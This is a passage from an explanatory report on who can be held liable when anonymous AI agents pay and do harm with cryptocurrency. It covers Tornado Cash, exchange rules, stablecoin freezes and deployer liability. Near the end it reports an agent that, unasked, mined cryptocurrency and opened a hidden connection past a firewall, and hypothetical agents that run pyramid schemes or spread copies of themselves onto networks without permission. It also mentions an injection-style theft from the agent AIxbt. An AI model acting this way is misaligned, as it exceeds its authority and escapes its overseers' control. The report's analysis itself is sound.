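He and colleagues argue that a victim has a legal remedy only if the action can be reliably traced to a definite legal person. Monitoring may show exactly what an anonymous agent did without identifying anyone the victim can sue. A bad reputation may deter the agent, but it doesn't repay the victim. Preventive controls help, but they will never stop all harm.

Deposits are useful because a named defendant may be bankrupt or live in a country that won't enforce the judgment. A contract that already holds a deposit can take it at once, without knowing whose it is. Maritime law takes a similar approach when a ship's owner is out of reach, by letting a court seize and sell the ship. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice and suggests that courts could likewise seize the money an AI agent operates with.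 A deposit is easier to seize than a private wallet, because the agent has already handed it over.

The designs in this section support He and colleagues' point about compensation. A forfeited usage-credit deposit goes to whoever submits the proof, while the contracts burn policy stakes and PrivateX402 collateral. The seller in a PrivateX402 dispute gets the money the customer owed it, but none of these designs pays an outsider whom the agent has harmed. Burning the money removes the incentive to invent a breach in order to collect it. Paying victims would require someone to judge their claims, though in theory that person could do so without knowing who the agent's principal is. Compensation would still be limited to the value of the deposit.

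A deposit that a judge could award to the victim would probably be more useful for a small loss than the name of the person behind the agent, because a lawsuit might cost more than it recovered. But a victim who loses a million dollars needs someone to sue, since few agents could lock up a deposit that large for an ordinary purchase.

### The rented server, with a deposit

Suppose the hosting company uses the anonymous credit system and requires a policy stake of $200. The deployer's agent uses a valid ticket to rent the $40 server, then attacks the shop, which loses $5,000 in sales. The agent used its ticket only once, so its secret stays hidden. After seeing the shop's logs, the hosting company has the $200 burned.

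This might deter a prankster, but not someone a competitor has paid $1,000 to attack the shop. The shop receives nothing. Even if the contract paid the shop the whole stake, that would cover 4% of its loss. To cover the full loss, every customer would have to stake $5,000 to rent a $40 server. At 5% interest, this would cost an honest customer about $21 a month, about half the price of the server.

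If the market-research firm had rented the server and a stranger had broken into it, the firm would lose its $200 too. It could object, but might have to give up its anonymity to do so.

Privacy Pools would help the shop even less. The deployer could fund the agent through the pool with honestly earned money, and the proof would correctly show that the money came from an approved deposit. The investigator could follow the payment from the server back to the pool, but would have only a list of possible depositors, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the attack.

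Monero can't run the contracts in these designs. A hosting company that takes Monero could still ask for a deposit and hold it itself, as a landlord does. The customer would have to trust the company to return the money, and would find it hard to sue without giving a name.

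## Who can be held to account when no operator controls the protocol

If a hosting company holds a customer's deposit, a court can order it to pay that money to a victim. Most financial law similarly relies on a company that handles the money, which officials can order to hand over a name, freeze an account or close down. Monero has no such company, and neither do some services that hide payments on transparent ledgers. US officials, judges and software developers have argued since 2022 about who, if anyone, has to answer for the best-known of these services, Tornado Cash.

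### Three answers to the same court order

Suppose the shop's investigator traces the money behind the $40 server to a mixer, a service that takes in many people's coins and pays out different ones. Some mixers are companies that hold their customers' coins, as Bitcoin Fog did. A company like that can obey almost any order. If it kept records, it can match the coins that reached the agent's wallet to the coins someone sent in. It can also freeze whatever it still holds and shut down. If it deleted its records, a court can at least order it to keep records from then on.

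Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum, which its developers uploaded in 2019. Judge Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. TREA* (TREA is the US Treasury), describes how one of its pools works:

1. A user sends exactly 100 ETH to a contract that accepts only that amount. Other users do the same.
2. The user gets a password for the deposit.
3. Later, the user gives a new address and proves that they have a valid password. The contract doesn't reveal which deposit the password belongs to.
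4. The contract sends 100 ETH to the new address.

As in Railgun, each withdrawal is hidden among the pool's earlier deposits. Topping up the new address with ETH for the network fee could link it to a known wallet, so many users instead pay a relayer, a third party who submits the withdrawal and takes the fee out of the 100 ETH. The relayer never controls the rest of the money.

At first, the developers could change the pools. In 2020 they gave up that power in a public procedure with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could alter, remove or switch off at least 20 of the contracts. People still controlled other parts, including the register of relayers. Holders of the TORN token could vote on some optional features, but not on the pools.

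Every payment on Monero is private, so it has no pools or passwords. With Tornado Cash, investigators can see on Ethereum's ledger which addresses put money into a pool and which took money out, and an exchange can refuse coins that came from one. Monero's ledger contains no equivalent list.

| | Who could identify the payer | Who could freeze the money | Who could stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
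| A company that mixes coins | The company, if it kept records | The company, while it holds the coins | The company, or police who seize its servers |
| A Tornado Cash pool | Only the user | Nobody, if the pool holds ETH | Nobody, though relayers can stop helping |
| Monero | Only the payer | Nobody | Nobody, unless the network's users all agree |

The table leaves out companies at the edges of these systems, such as an exchange that sold the deployer the coins. It also leaves out tokens with an issuer. Some pools could hold USDC, and if Circle froze a pool's balance, it would freeze every user's money along with the suspect's. (Privacy Pools falls between the first two rows, since one company decides which deposits users can withdraw privately.)

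### Can a government sanction code that nobody owns?

The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. Fidelity's *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*, a wire story from March 2025, reports that OFAC believed Tornado Cash had helped launder more than $455 million stolen by Lazarus, a hacking group backed by North Korea. The sanctions covered the website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts, including the 20 or so that nobody could change. Americans could no longer legally deal with any of them.

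Six users sued, with funding from Coinbase. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers. Another, Kevin Vitale, started using it after somebody linked his cryptocurrency activity to his home address.

The case depended on whether the unchangeable smart contracts were "property". A 1977 law allows the president to block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and OFAC's regulations define property broadly, including contracts and services "of any nature". In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the smart contracts did not qualify as property, contracts or services.

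Willett began with the ordinary meaning of property, which is something a person can own. An owner can use a thing, dispose of it and keep other people away from it, but nobody can do the last two with a Tornado Cash pool.

The Treasury argued that the pools were contracts in the legal sense because the developers had published them as an offer to the public. The lower court had agreed and compared them to a vending machine, through which an owner can make a binding offer to any customer without being present. The appeals court replied that the owner of a vending machine can restock it, change the prices or unplug it. The developers had no such control over the pools after 2020, so a user who deposited money had nobody to make an agreement with.

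The court also found that the pools were not a service, because a service requires human effort and the code was more like a tool that people use to provide one.

One passage explains why sanctions were a poor fit even apart from the wording of the law. The North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money from the pools while the sanctions were in force, and the people behind Tornado Cash "would be powerless to stop them" even if they wanted to. The sanctions did bind people who obey US law, like Almeida. They could also create legal trouble for someone who had done nothing, because anyone can send coins through Tornado Cash to a stranger's address without the stranger's consent.

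The ruling is narrow. It doesn't protect contracts that somebody can still change, and it doesn't decide whether the people around Tornado Cash form an organisation that OFAC could sanction. The judges invited Congress to update the law.

In March 2025 the Treasury removed all of Tornado Cash from the sanctions list, not only the contracts that the Fifth Circuit had discussed. In its *Notice* (2025), the Treasury told the trial court that this made the case moot. *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, quotes the official reason, a review of "novel legal and policy issues". The Treasury did not say that it accepted the Fifth Circuit's reading.

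Criminals still use the pools. *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* (Barrington, 2026) reported in November that a thief had begun to move tens of millions of dollars into the pools after two months of inactivity.

No court appears to have applied this reasoning to Monero, and it would not fit perfectly. Monero's users can change its rules by installing new software, as they have done several times, whereas nobody can change a Tornado Cash pool. But no individual user can keep anyone else off the network, and the Fifth Circuit treated the power to exclude as essential to ownership. The argument that Monero's protocol isn't property therefore looks fairly strong. People do own the coins, so the Treasury could legally block those of a sanctioned person, but Monero's ledger is designed to make them hard to find.

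The decision may also encourage developers to give up control of their contracts. According to Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink*, developers who keep the ability to upgrade a contract may expose it to sanctions, yet some legislation requires certain projects to keep that ability. Giving it up avoids the legal risk, at least under this law, but leaves developers unable to fix bugs or block thieves.

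### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Sanctions law asked what Tornado Cash is. The criminal case against Roman Storm, one of its developers, asks what he did.

In August 2025 a jury in Manhattan convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to evade sanctions. The conviction carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports Storm.

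Storm then asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him. She can do that only if no rational juror could find that the evidence proved every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* notes that such acquittals are rare. After a hearing in April 2026, The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid* reported that she might not decide soon.

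Prosecutors wanted to retry Storm on the two undecided charges in October 2026. In August, Failla moved the retrial to 26 April 2027 but had still not ruled on the request for acquittal, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Sentencing for the existing conviction may also be delayed. If Failla acquits Storm, prosecutors will have to decide whether to continue with a case their own superiors have scrutinized, according to DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal*.

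The Fifth Circuit's ruling doesn't settle the criminal case against Storm, because its decisions don't bind courts in New York and a person can commit a crime with a tool that nobody owns. Prosecutors say Storm went on operating Tornado Cash after the sanctions of August 2022. Nobody could operate the pools by then, so the dispute is about the parts that people did run. It is also unclear whether someone can be guilty of conspiring to evade sanctions that an appeals court later found unlawful.

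### Should developers answer for what users do?

The best argument for prosecuting a developer is based on what they do after finishing the code. A developer who runs a popular service for accessing the pools, earns money from it and learns that thieves use it can choose each day whether to keep running it. If the law ignored that choice, anyone could set up a laundering service, make its core unchangeable, and profit from the rest with no legal risk.

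A related argument is that honest users unintentionally help the thieves. When stolen money leaves a pool, each innocent deposit is another place it could have come from. Judges considered this argument in the appeal of Roman Sterlingov, whom a jury had convicted over Bitcoin Fog. The Rage, a news site critical of these prosecutions, understood the judges to suggest that once criminals use a mixer, all the money entering it could count towards the criminal conspiracy, because the legitimate coins provide cover. But Bitcoin Fog held its customers' coins, so its operator could have turned customers away.

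That reasoning becomes uncomfortable when it extends to users as well as operators. Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that a prosecutor at Storm's hearing seemed to imply that people whose funds had mixed with criminal funds in Tornado Cash might also be liable. That could include Almeida, whose donation may well have shared a pool with North Korean money.

Storm's supporters argue that developers shouldn't be held responsible for what strangers do with their code. In a brief to the court, the DeFi Education Fund warned that upholding the conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code someone later misuses. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* quotes the brief and describes two attempts to change the law. The House of Representatives passed the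 CLARITY Act by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025, and members of both parties introduced a bill in February 2026 to protect developers from prosecution.

Storm's side can also cite guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces money-laundering rules. According to The Rage, FinCEN has held since 2014 that services that never take custody of customers' money don't have to identify those customers. A developer who relied on that guidance would have reason to feel misled if charged with running an unlicensed money transmitter.

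The warning about unlimited power seems overstated, because a court could convict someone for running a website and collecting fees without making it a crime to publish code. But nobody has clearly defined the difference, so a developer who wants to stay within the law has to guess whether maintaining an interface, fixing a bug or holding a token counts as running the service.

The outcome of Storm's case hardly matters for attribution, because he can't tell an investigator who made a deposit. Punishing developers might discourage people from building or maintaining such tools, which could make future payments easier to trace, but past payments will stay hidden.

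The theory used against Storm would also be harder to apply to Monero's developers. They publish software that other people choose to run, and donors pay for much of their work. Users' payments don't pass through a relayer register or a website that the developers control. A prosecutor would have to argue that writing the software was the offence. The DeFi Education Fund fears that prosecutors will make this argument, though the case against Storm may not depend on it.

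### What the FATF expects of exchanges

Regulators have mostly made rules for the companies around the protocols, not for the protocols themselves. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the global standards against money laundering, which countries put into their own law. These standards cover exchanges, custodians and other businesses that handle cryptocurrency for customers.

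The *Targeted Update on Implementation of the FATF Standards* (FATF, July 2026) sorts "decentralised" services by who controls them. The standards apply if somebody controls the service in practice, even if officials can't readily work out who. They don't apply to a service that nobody controls, although the FATF asks countries to find other ways of reducing the risk. A Tornado Cash pool would therefore seem to be outside the standards, but a company that ran the pool's website might be covered.

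This has had little practical effect so far. Of 142 jurisdictions that answered the FATF's questions on the subject, 132 had not identified any decentralised service on their territory that the standards cover. Four required such services to get a licence or register, and only two had licensed or registered one.

The "Travel Rule" is more relevant to payments. When a customer of one exchange sends coins to a customer of another, it requires the first exchange to collect the names of the sender and the recipient and pass them to the second. Both exchanges keep the names. An investigator who knew about the transfer could get them from either exchange, even if the coins were Monero and the ledger showed neither party.

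By 2026, 91 of the 109 jurisdictions the FATF surveyed had passed the rule into law, up from 85 of 117 a year earlier. But 55 of the 91 had not yet taken any enforcement or supervisory action under it. The jurisdictions reported these figures themselves, and the FATF did not check them.

### Whom the EU's ban binds

The European Union will go further. From July 2027, Article 79 of its Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will prohibit exchanges, custodians and other crypto-asset service providers from offering anonymous accounts or holding privacy-enhancing coins for customers, as Basis Desk's *Why Privacy Coins Face Delistings Under AML & MiCA* (2026) explains. Article 79 also binds banks and other financial institutions that keep accounts.

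The ban does not apply to people who hold Monero in their own wallets. They can still own it, run the network's software and pay each other directly. The ban probably doesn't apply to a hosting company that accepts Monero for its own servers either, because the company is selling servers rather than a crypto service.

The effect on an agent therefore depends on who keeps its keys. If a custodial platform in the EU manages the wallet, the platform is probably a crypto-asset service provider and won't be able to offer Monero. If the developer stores the key on a rented machine, the ban doesn't affect the wallet, but the developer will no longer be able to fill it from an EU exchange.

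The hosting company has to pay for electricity and equipment in ordinary money. If no regulated exchange will buy its Monero, it may stop accepting the currency, which would also affect agents indirectly by leaving them fewer places to spend it.

### The delistings of November 2026

Two large exchanges announced in November that they would drop Monero. *Анонимная криптовалюта Monero потеряла 13% на делистинге с крупной биржи*, from the Russian business outlet RBC's РБК Крипто, reported that KuCoin had followed MEXC and that Monero's price had fallen by 13%.

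KuCoin's notice set 30 November as the last day of trading in four markets, where customers had exchanged Monero for Bitcoin, ETH and the stablecoins USDT and USDC. EconoTimes' *Four Monero Spot Pairs Face KuCoin Delisting on Nov. 30* (2026) added that KuCoin had already closed deposits permanently and customers had until 31 December to withdraw their coins.

The EU's ban is one plausible motive. KuCoin (2025) announced a year earlier that its European company had obtained a licence in Austria to serve 29 countries, and a licensed group has a good reason to drop Monero before July 2027. But other exchanges dropped it for similar reasons long before the ban, and regulators outside Europe have also been pressing exchanges. The FATF describes countries that allow exchanges to operate but restrict privacy coins, and Dubai has banned Monero.

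The deadlines will make attribution harder. Until December, KuCoin knew which customers held Monero and how much. Customers who don't want to sell have to move their coins off the exchange, and many will presumably move them to their own wallets. KuCoin will still have a record of each withdrawal, but it won't see what happens to the coins afterward, and it will no longer be able to report that a named customer has deposited Monero.

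Earlier delistings didn't drive Monero's users away, according to TRM Labs' figures. MEXC's *Monero Usage Holds Firm Despite Exchange Delistings, TRM Labs Finds* (2026), which the exchange carried nine months before it delisted Monero itself, reports that 48% of the darknet markets (hidden websites that sell mostly illegal goods) that opened in 2025 accepted only Monero. Ransomware gangs still mostly took Bitcoin, perhaps because their victims can buy it more easily.

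Other evidence suggests delistings do push some people away. A second article on MEXC quotes the cybercrime researcher Eric Jardine, who saw "a significant increase in bitcoin inflows" after large exchanges dropped Monero. The article also notes that steady use of Monero doesn't mean people can easily sell large amounts of it. Monero use could stay steady while Bitcoin inflows rise if people who need to turn their money into dollars have moved to Bitcoin and those who spend Monero directly have stayed.

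### An agent that never uses an exchange

Exchange rules work best when someone moves money into or out of the private ledger. If the deployer bought 0.5 XMR from an exchange, the exchange has a name, an amount and a date. If the deployer later sells Monero for dollars through a second exchange, that exchange has the same kind of record. Each record gives an investigator someone to question, though neither shows what the coins paid for.

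Suppose instead that the agent earns its own money. It collects price data, sells it to other agents for 0.2 XMR a week, and spends the proceeds on servers. No exchange handles any of these payments. The Travel Rule doesn't apply, because no regulated company sends or receives anything, and neither does the EU's ban, because there is no account of the kind it prohibits. The hosting company may eventually sell its Monero, but that would identify only the hosting company, which the investigator had already found.

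The FATF recognises this problem for all cryptocurrencies. When two people pay each other from wallets they control themselves, which it calls "unhosted" wallets, no business has a duty to report suspicious payments, and the FATF describes this as a structural gap in the rules. Of 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of such payments, 58 called it high. Yet only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collected figures on how much money moves this way, and data companies' estimates differ so much that the FATF couldn't publish a reliable total.

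Investigators can at least see payments between self-held wallets on Base, but an agent that earns and spends only in Monero leaves no readable trail and no customer file. Nobody has measured how many agents do this. There are probably few now, because most documented agent payments use USDC and an agent can rely on Monero alone only if enough sellers accept it.

Deployers can also look for a company that doesn't follow the rules. The FATF found that some offshore exchanges advise customers to hide their location or give false information. About a third of the jurisdictions with licensing rules (39 of 114) said they required licences from local exchanges and from some foreign exchanges that serve their residents. These jurisdictions still have to enforce the requirement against companies with no office or staff in the country.

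The FATF's July update also discusses AI agents, but as tools for crime rather than customers. The FATF warns that agents could find flaws in smart contracts, write code to exploit them and help plan how to move the stolen money. Criminals can avoid the safeguards of commercial AI services by running openly available models on their own hardware. In one type of scam, attackers used fake profiles and deepfake video interviews to pose as recruiters, and stole more than $1 million after victims installed malware or gave access to their wallets.

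The FATF advises authorities to improve their AI skills and supervise exchanges more closely. That may help after a large theft, when the thief wants to cash out. It would do little about the agent that rented the server, because that agent stole nothing and may never need to exchange its cryptocurrency for dollars.

### Why stablecoin issuers can do more

A stablecoin has a company behind it, and in March the FATF asked countries to make much more use of that fact. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) counted more than 250 stablecoins in mid-2025, with a total value above $300 billion. It also cited a Chainalysis estimate that stablecoins made up 84% of illicit cryptocurrency transactions by value in 2025. Stablecoins appeal to criminals, as they do to other users, because their price is steady and they are easy to trade.

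That share is a useful corrective to the attention that Monero gets. Most illicit money that Chainalysis can see moves in tokens that a company could freeze. (A firm that analyses public ledgers will miss much of what happens on a private one, so the true share may be lower.)

The FATF recommends that countries require issuers to have several powers. An issuer can freeze tokens so that the holder can't move them, or burn (destroy) them. It can keep a deny-list of addresses that may not transact, or a much stricter allow-list of the only addresses that may. It can also check the identity of anyone who redeems tokens for dollars.

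An issuer can freeze an address without knowing whose it is. Suppose a competitor paid the deployer 1,000 USDC to attack the shop, and the investigator has found the address on Base where the money is still held. Circle could freeze it at the request of the authorities. The shop would not have a name yet, but the deployer would have to abandon the $1,000 or come forward to claim it. On Monero, the investigator could not find the money, and no company could freeze it even if the investigator did.

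Freezing funds is less effective when they move quickly, and new x402 wallets typically start spending within minutes of their first deposit. By the time the shop is back online, the agent's wallet may be empty and the $40 may belong to the hosting company, which has done nothing wrong. Freezing is therefore better suited to large sums that stay in one wallet than to small payments that an agent makes as soon as it has a budget.

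A freeze can also harm honest users, because it can come before any trial. A firm whose agent unknowingly accepted stolen USDC could lose the use of its money while it contests the freeze. An allow-list would be more restrictive, because an agent would need someone's approval before it could pay anyone.

Criminals have tried to get the convenience of a stablecoin without the risk that its issuer will freeze their funds. The FATF describes a Cambodian financial group that laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. After a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in one of the group's wallets, the group launched its own dollar token and advertised it as impossible to freeze.

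A token redeemable for dollars is still easier for governments to attack than Monero. Its value depends on a company's promise to pay out dollars, so the company has to hold reserves in a bank or in other assets. A government can take legal action against the company and seize those reserves. Nobody promises to redeem Monero, so it has no reserves to seize.

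## When the deployer is liable, and when the deployer cannot be found

Exchanges and stablecoin issuers can help officials trace or freeze money, but a shop that has lost a weekend's sales needs someone to pay for the damage. Under present law that has to be a person or a company, most obviously the deployer, and can't be the agent. Courts have only begun to work out when deployers owe compensation. The shop also has to find the deployer, and the payment is only one source of evidence for that.

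### Why nobody can sue an agent

AI systems are not legal persons in the United States. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, explains that software can't own property, take on obligations or bear liability, so courts have to assign responsibility to a user, a developer, a platform operator or another party that the law recognises. Corporations aren't human either, but legislation lets them own property and defend lawsuits in their own names. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a similar status of "electronic persons" for some robots, but the EU never created one.

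In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after the chatbot on its website misinformed a customer about refunds. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but the tribunal rejected this. The decision was on a small claim and doesn't bind other courts, but the result was unsurprising.

### What the deployer may have to answer for

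If the market-research firm had ordered an attack on the shop, it would be liable, because using software doesn't excuse a deliberate wrong. Suppose instead that the firm told its agent to collect the shop's prices as fast as possible, and the agent rented the $40 server and sent so many requests that the shop's website failed.

The shop would like to apply a rule from agency law that makes employers pay for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites the American version, which excludes employees' private projects. The American rules also make a principal liable for acts it authorised or later approved, and for carelessness in choosing or supervising an agent. But these rules were written for human agents, and the standard American summary of agency law treats a computer program as a tool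 of the person using it. Some scholars argue that even a careful deployer should automatically be liable for an AI agent's mistakes, but this isn't settled law.

Negligence is a safer claim because it works even if the agent is only a tool. The shop would have to show that the firm failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by setting no limit on requests, and that this caused the loss. Few courts have decided what reasonable care means for someone running an agent. Many courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which may include missed sales. If a stranger had broken into the server, the shop would also have to explain why the firm should pay for somebody else's crime.

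Arbel and colleagues would hold human owners responsible for harm the owners could reasonably have prevented. For other harm, they think liability deters nothing and may be unfair. The shop could reply that the firm chose to use an agent and profits from it, while the shop had no say in that choice.

Product liability mainly applies to whoever made or supplied a defective product, so it may not cover a firm that only used someone else's agent. US courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims over the Character.AI chatbot app go ahead, without deciding whether the company was liable. New EU rules treat software as a product and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. But they only compensate individuals for injury and for damage to private property or data, so a company could not use them to recover lost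 sales.

The shop has no contract with the firm, but the hosting company does. Under US federal law, a contract isn't invalid merely because software made it, as long as the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The hosting company could therefore sue the firm for breaking its terms of use.

Liability is less clear when an agent exceeds its authority. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, describes a company that cuts its buying agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If the agent were a person, the seller could often enforce the deal, provided the company had made it look authorised. Courts might extend that rule to software, but Reid and colleagues expect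 the company to rely in practice on the marketplace's dispute process.

### Every claim needs a link to a person

All of these claims depend on the shop knowing whose agent it was. Arbel and colleagues call the connection between an AI's action and a human principal "thin" identity and argue that nobody can begin to assess negligence without it.

They illustrate the problem with a fictional household in 2030. The owner lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap helper agents. Three months later, FBI agents tell the owner that the home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The helpers no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection. That agent called itself a version of Claude, but this doesn't make Claude's developer,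 Anthropic, responsible. A user probably started it, and it may not have been Claude.

Arbel and colleagues point out that anyone who uses an agent risks a lawsuit over it and so has some reason to make its actions hard to trace. Private payments could therefore attract careless deployers as well as criminals and firms with trade secrets.

Even a perfect link between an agent and its principal is of limited use if the principal is bankrupt or out of reach. Arbel and colleagues also expect agents to cause harm that no human could reasonably have prevented, so they want the law to impose costs on agents directly. This would require "thick" identity, a way to tell agents apart by their goals. Other scholars, such as Jack Balkin, think the law only needs to allocate rights and duties among humans. For the shop, Balkin's approach is enough if the human is reachable and solvent.

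### Does cryptocurrency create new kinds of harm?

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that it does, and identify three:

- **Autonomy:** no bank or government can easily stop or reverse an agent's payments, or remove a harmful smart contract that it has published.
- **Anonymity:** nobody may be able to trace harmful activity to a particular agent, or even tell that an AI was involved.
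- **Automaticity:** contracts that pay out automatically help an agent hire people who would otherwise have no reason to trust it.

In one example, a deployer tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency however it sees fit, and the agent publishes a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract can keep taking victims' money after somebody switches the agent off. The victims can't find the agent, and researchers can't count how many other agents are doing the same thing. The agent could also put some of the proceeds into a second contract that pays a bounty for a crime. Whoever claims the bounty might not know that an AI offered it.

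Marino and Juels mostly have pseudonymous ledgers such as Ethereum in mind. Monero strengthens their point about anonymity but weakens their example, because it has no smart contracts on which to run a pyramid scheme or a bounty. An agent using both Monero's anonymity and smart contracts would have to move money between ledgers, which might give investigators something to trace.

One proposal is that researchers develop four groups of safeguards. The first is to test agents before release for their ability and tendency to misuse cryptocurrency, including agents without a wallet, because they might learn to create one. The second is to build in limits, such as spending caps, wallets that need a human's signature, reversible transactions and off switches for smart contracts. The third is to monitor ledgers for harmful agent activity, and the fourth is to require evidence of human approval for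 unusual payments.

Testing, spending caps and human signatures would still work with Monero, because developers and deployers can apply them before the agent pays. But monitoring by outsiders would mostly fail. A deployer who intends harm can leave out the caps and signatures, so these safeguards mainly protect against accidents and thefts.

Marino and Juels concede that reasonable people may disagree with them. Exchanges can identify users, stablecoin issuers can freeze money, and Ethereum's users have reversed transactions at least once. AI errors and misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) may prove less serious than many fear. Critics could also say that AI agents would only cause harms that people already cause with cryptocurrency. Marino and Juels reply that agents differ from human criminals because they can operate at great scale and can err or pursue goals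 that nobody gave them.

That reply is more convincing about autonomy than about anonymity. People have used the same tools to hide payments for years, and having an agent make a payment doesn't make it easier to hide. The new problem is that a deployer might end up with an untraceable agent that does harm, without having intended the harm or the untraceability.

### Three incidents and their deployers

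Marino and Juels open with three real mishaps. The original accounts differ from their summaries in ways that affect who might be responsible.

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away tokens worth about $450,000. Marino and Juels write that it was trying to tip someone $100 in SOL, Solana's currency. Its deployer, writing as pashpashpash, gives a different account in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent had $50,000, a Twitter account and instructions to have fun. Strangers had created a token in its name and given the agent 5% of the supply, and it had a habit of buying small amounts of the token for people who begged it for money.

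A software error then ended the agent's session, and the agent lost its memory of the gift. When someone asked for 4 SOL (about $320), it bought roughly $300 worth of tokens and checked its balance only afterwards. It treated the wallet's entire balance of 52 million tokens as the new purchase and sent it all.

OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the tokens at $441,000, while ForkLog puts them at about $250,000. The OECD entry, whose text is AI-generated, attributes the transfer to a misreading of the request. The deployer attributes it to lost memory, which is a more detailed and more plausible explanation.

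The deployer was publicly known. Nik Pash, whom the OECD entry names, had been running the agent in public and published the explanation. A private ledger would have hidden the size of the gift from onlookers, but not Pash's connection to the agent.

In the second case, Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from servers where researchers were training an agent, according to their paper *Let It Flow* (2025). They first suspected a faulty setting or a break-in. But the alerts kept coming, and when the researchers compared the times with their logs, they found that the traffic always coincided with sessions in which the agent was using tools and running code.

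The agent had used some of the servers' processors to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing computing work in return for new coins. It had also opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, which can let someone get past a firewall. Nobody had asked for either, and the task didn't require them. Marino and Juels write that the agent opened such connections to mine, but the researchers report the mining and the connection as separate behaviours.

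Here the deployer was known from the start, because the agent ran on its developers' own servers. It was harder to tell whether the agent or an intruder had caused the traffic, but the logs made that clear. The account leaves out which currency the agent mined and who would have received it. A private currency would have made the proceeds harder to trace, but wouldn't have affected the firewall alerts or the logs.

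In the third case, an attacker took about 55 ETH, worth some $100,000, from AIxbt, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets. Marino and Juels describe the theft as a command injection attack, in which an attacker gets a system to execute commands, but The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) presents this only as a possibility. The agent's maintainer said that someone had gained access to its control dashboard, and that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". The Block also reports that two "malicious replies" prompted the transfer. Both statements could be true if the intruder used the dashboard to issue the replies, but no detailed technical account was available at the time.

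The Block names the maintainer only as "0rxbt", so the public had a point of contact but no legal name. The pseudonym was known because the maintainer ran a well-known account, not because of the payment. Private payments would have mattered more for finding the thief than for identifying the maintainer.

Payment privacy would not have hidden the deployer in any of the three cases, but this doesn't show that it rarely matters, because these cases were easy to learn about. Two of the agents were public characters and the third was in its developer's own data centre. If an anonymous deployer's agent caused similar harm, the victim might never discover that an AI agent was involved, and the incident wouldn't appear on a list like this one.

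### Records outside the ledger

An investigator who can't follow a payment can still ask other companies what they know. The most useful records are likely to be these:

| Who may have records | What they may show | Why they may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The company that provides the AI model | The customer's account, and the agent's instructions and replies | The deployer runs a downloaded model, or the company has deleted the logs |
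| The company that hosts the agent | The customer's account, connection addresses, and when the agent was running | The host asks for no name, or keeps few logs |
| Sellers, including the server's hosting company | Orders, messages and connection addresses | The seller requires no account |
| Social media and email companies | Who registered and used the agent's accounts | The agent has no accounts |
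| The deployer | Instructions, approvals and each action the agent took | The deployer deletes or withholds them |

In the United States, the shop could sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order companies to hand over records. It would start with the company that rented out the server, whose logs might show the IP address the order came from. If that address belongs to another hosting company, where the agent was running, the second company may know the deployer's name or which AI model the agent was calling. The shop could take these steps whether the agent paid in USDC or Monero.

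The model provider's records could be better evidence than any payment. They might show whether the deployer told the agent to take the shop offline or only to collect prices. That could decide whether the shop can show a deliberate wrong or has to prove negligence. But the same records may contain the firm's business plans and details of its other customers, so a court would have good reason to limit what the shop can see.

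The shop also has to act quickly, because companies often delete logs after a while. If the chain includes three companies in three countries, the shop may need three court orders, and the last company may have deleted its logs by the time its order arrives.

### When an organisation can't say whose agent it was

Finding the organisation may not reveal which person was in charge of the agent. Reid and colleagues describe three ways in which organisations lose that connection:

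- **Shared credentials:** the agent works through an account that several people use, or that isn't linked to anyone.
- **Agents with many users:** the organisation doesn't record whom the agent was working for on each task.
- **Missing identity records:** the organisation's systems don't link the agent to an accountable person.

Suppose 12 analysts at the market-research firm use one agent through a shared account. The firm can tell from its logs that the agent rented the server, but not which analyst told it to. Reid and colleagues say that organisations can prevent this with mature technology. Like NIST, they want each agent to have its own identifier and owner. They also want the organisation to decide in advance who is accountable for the agent.

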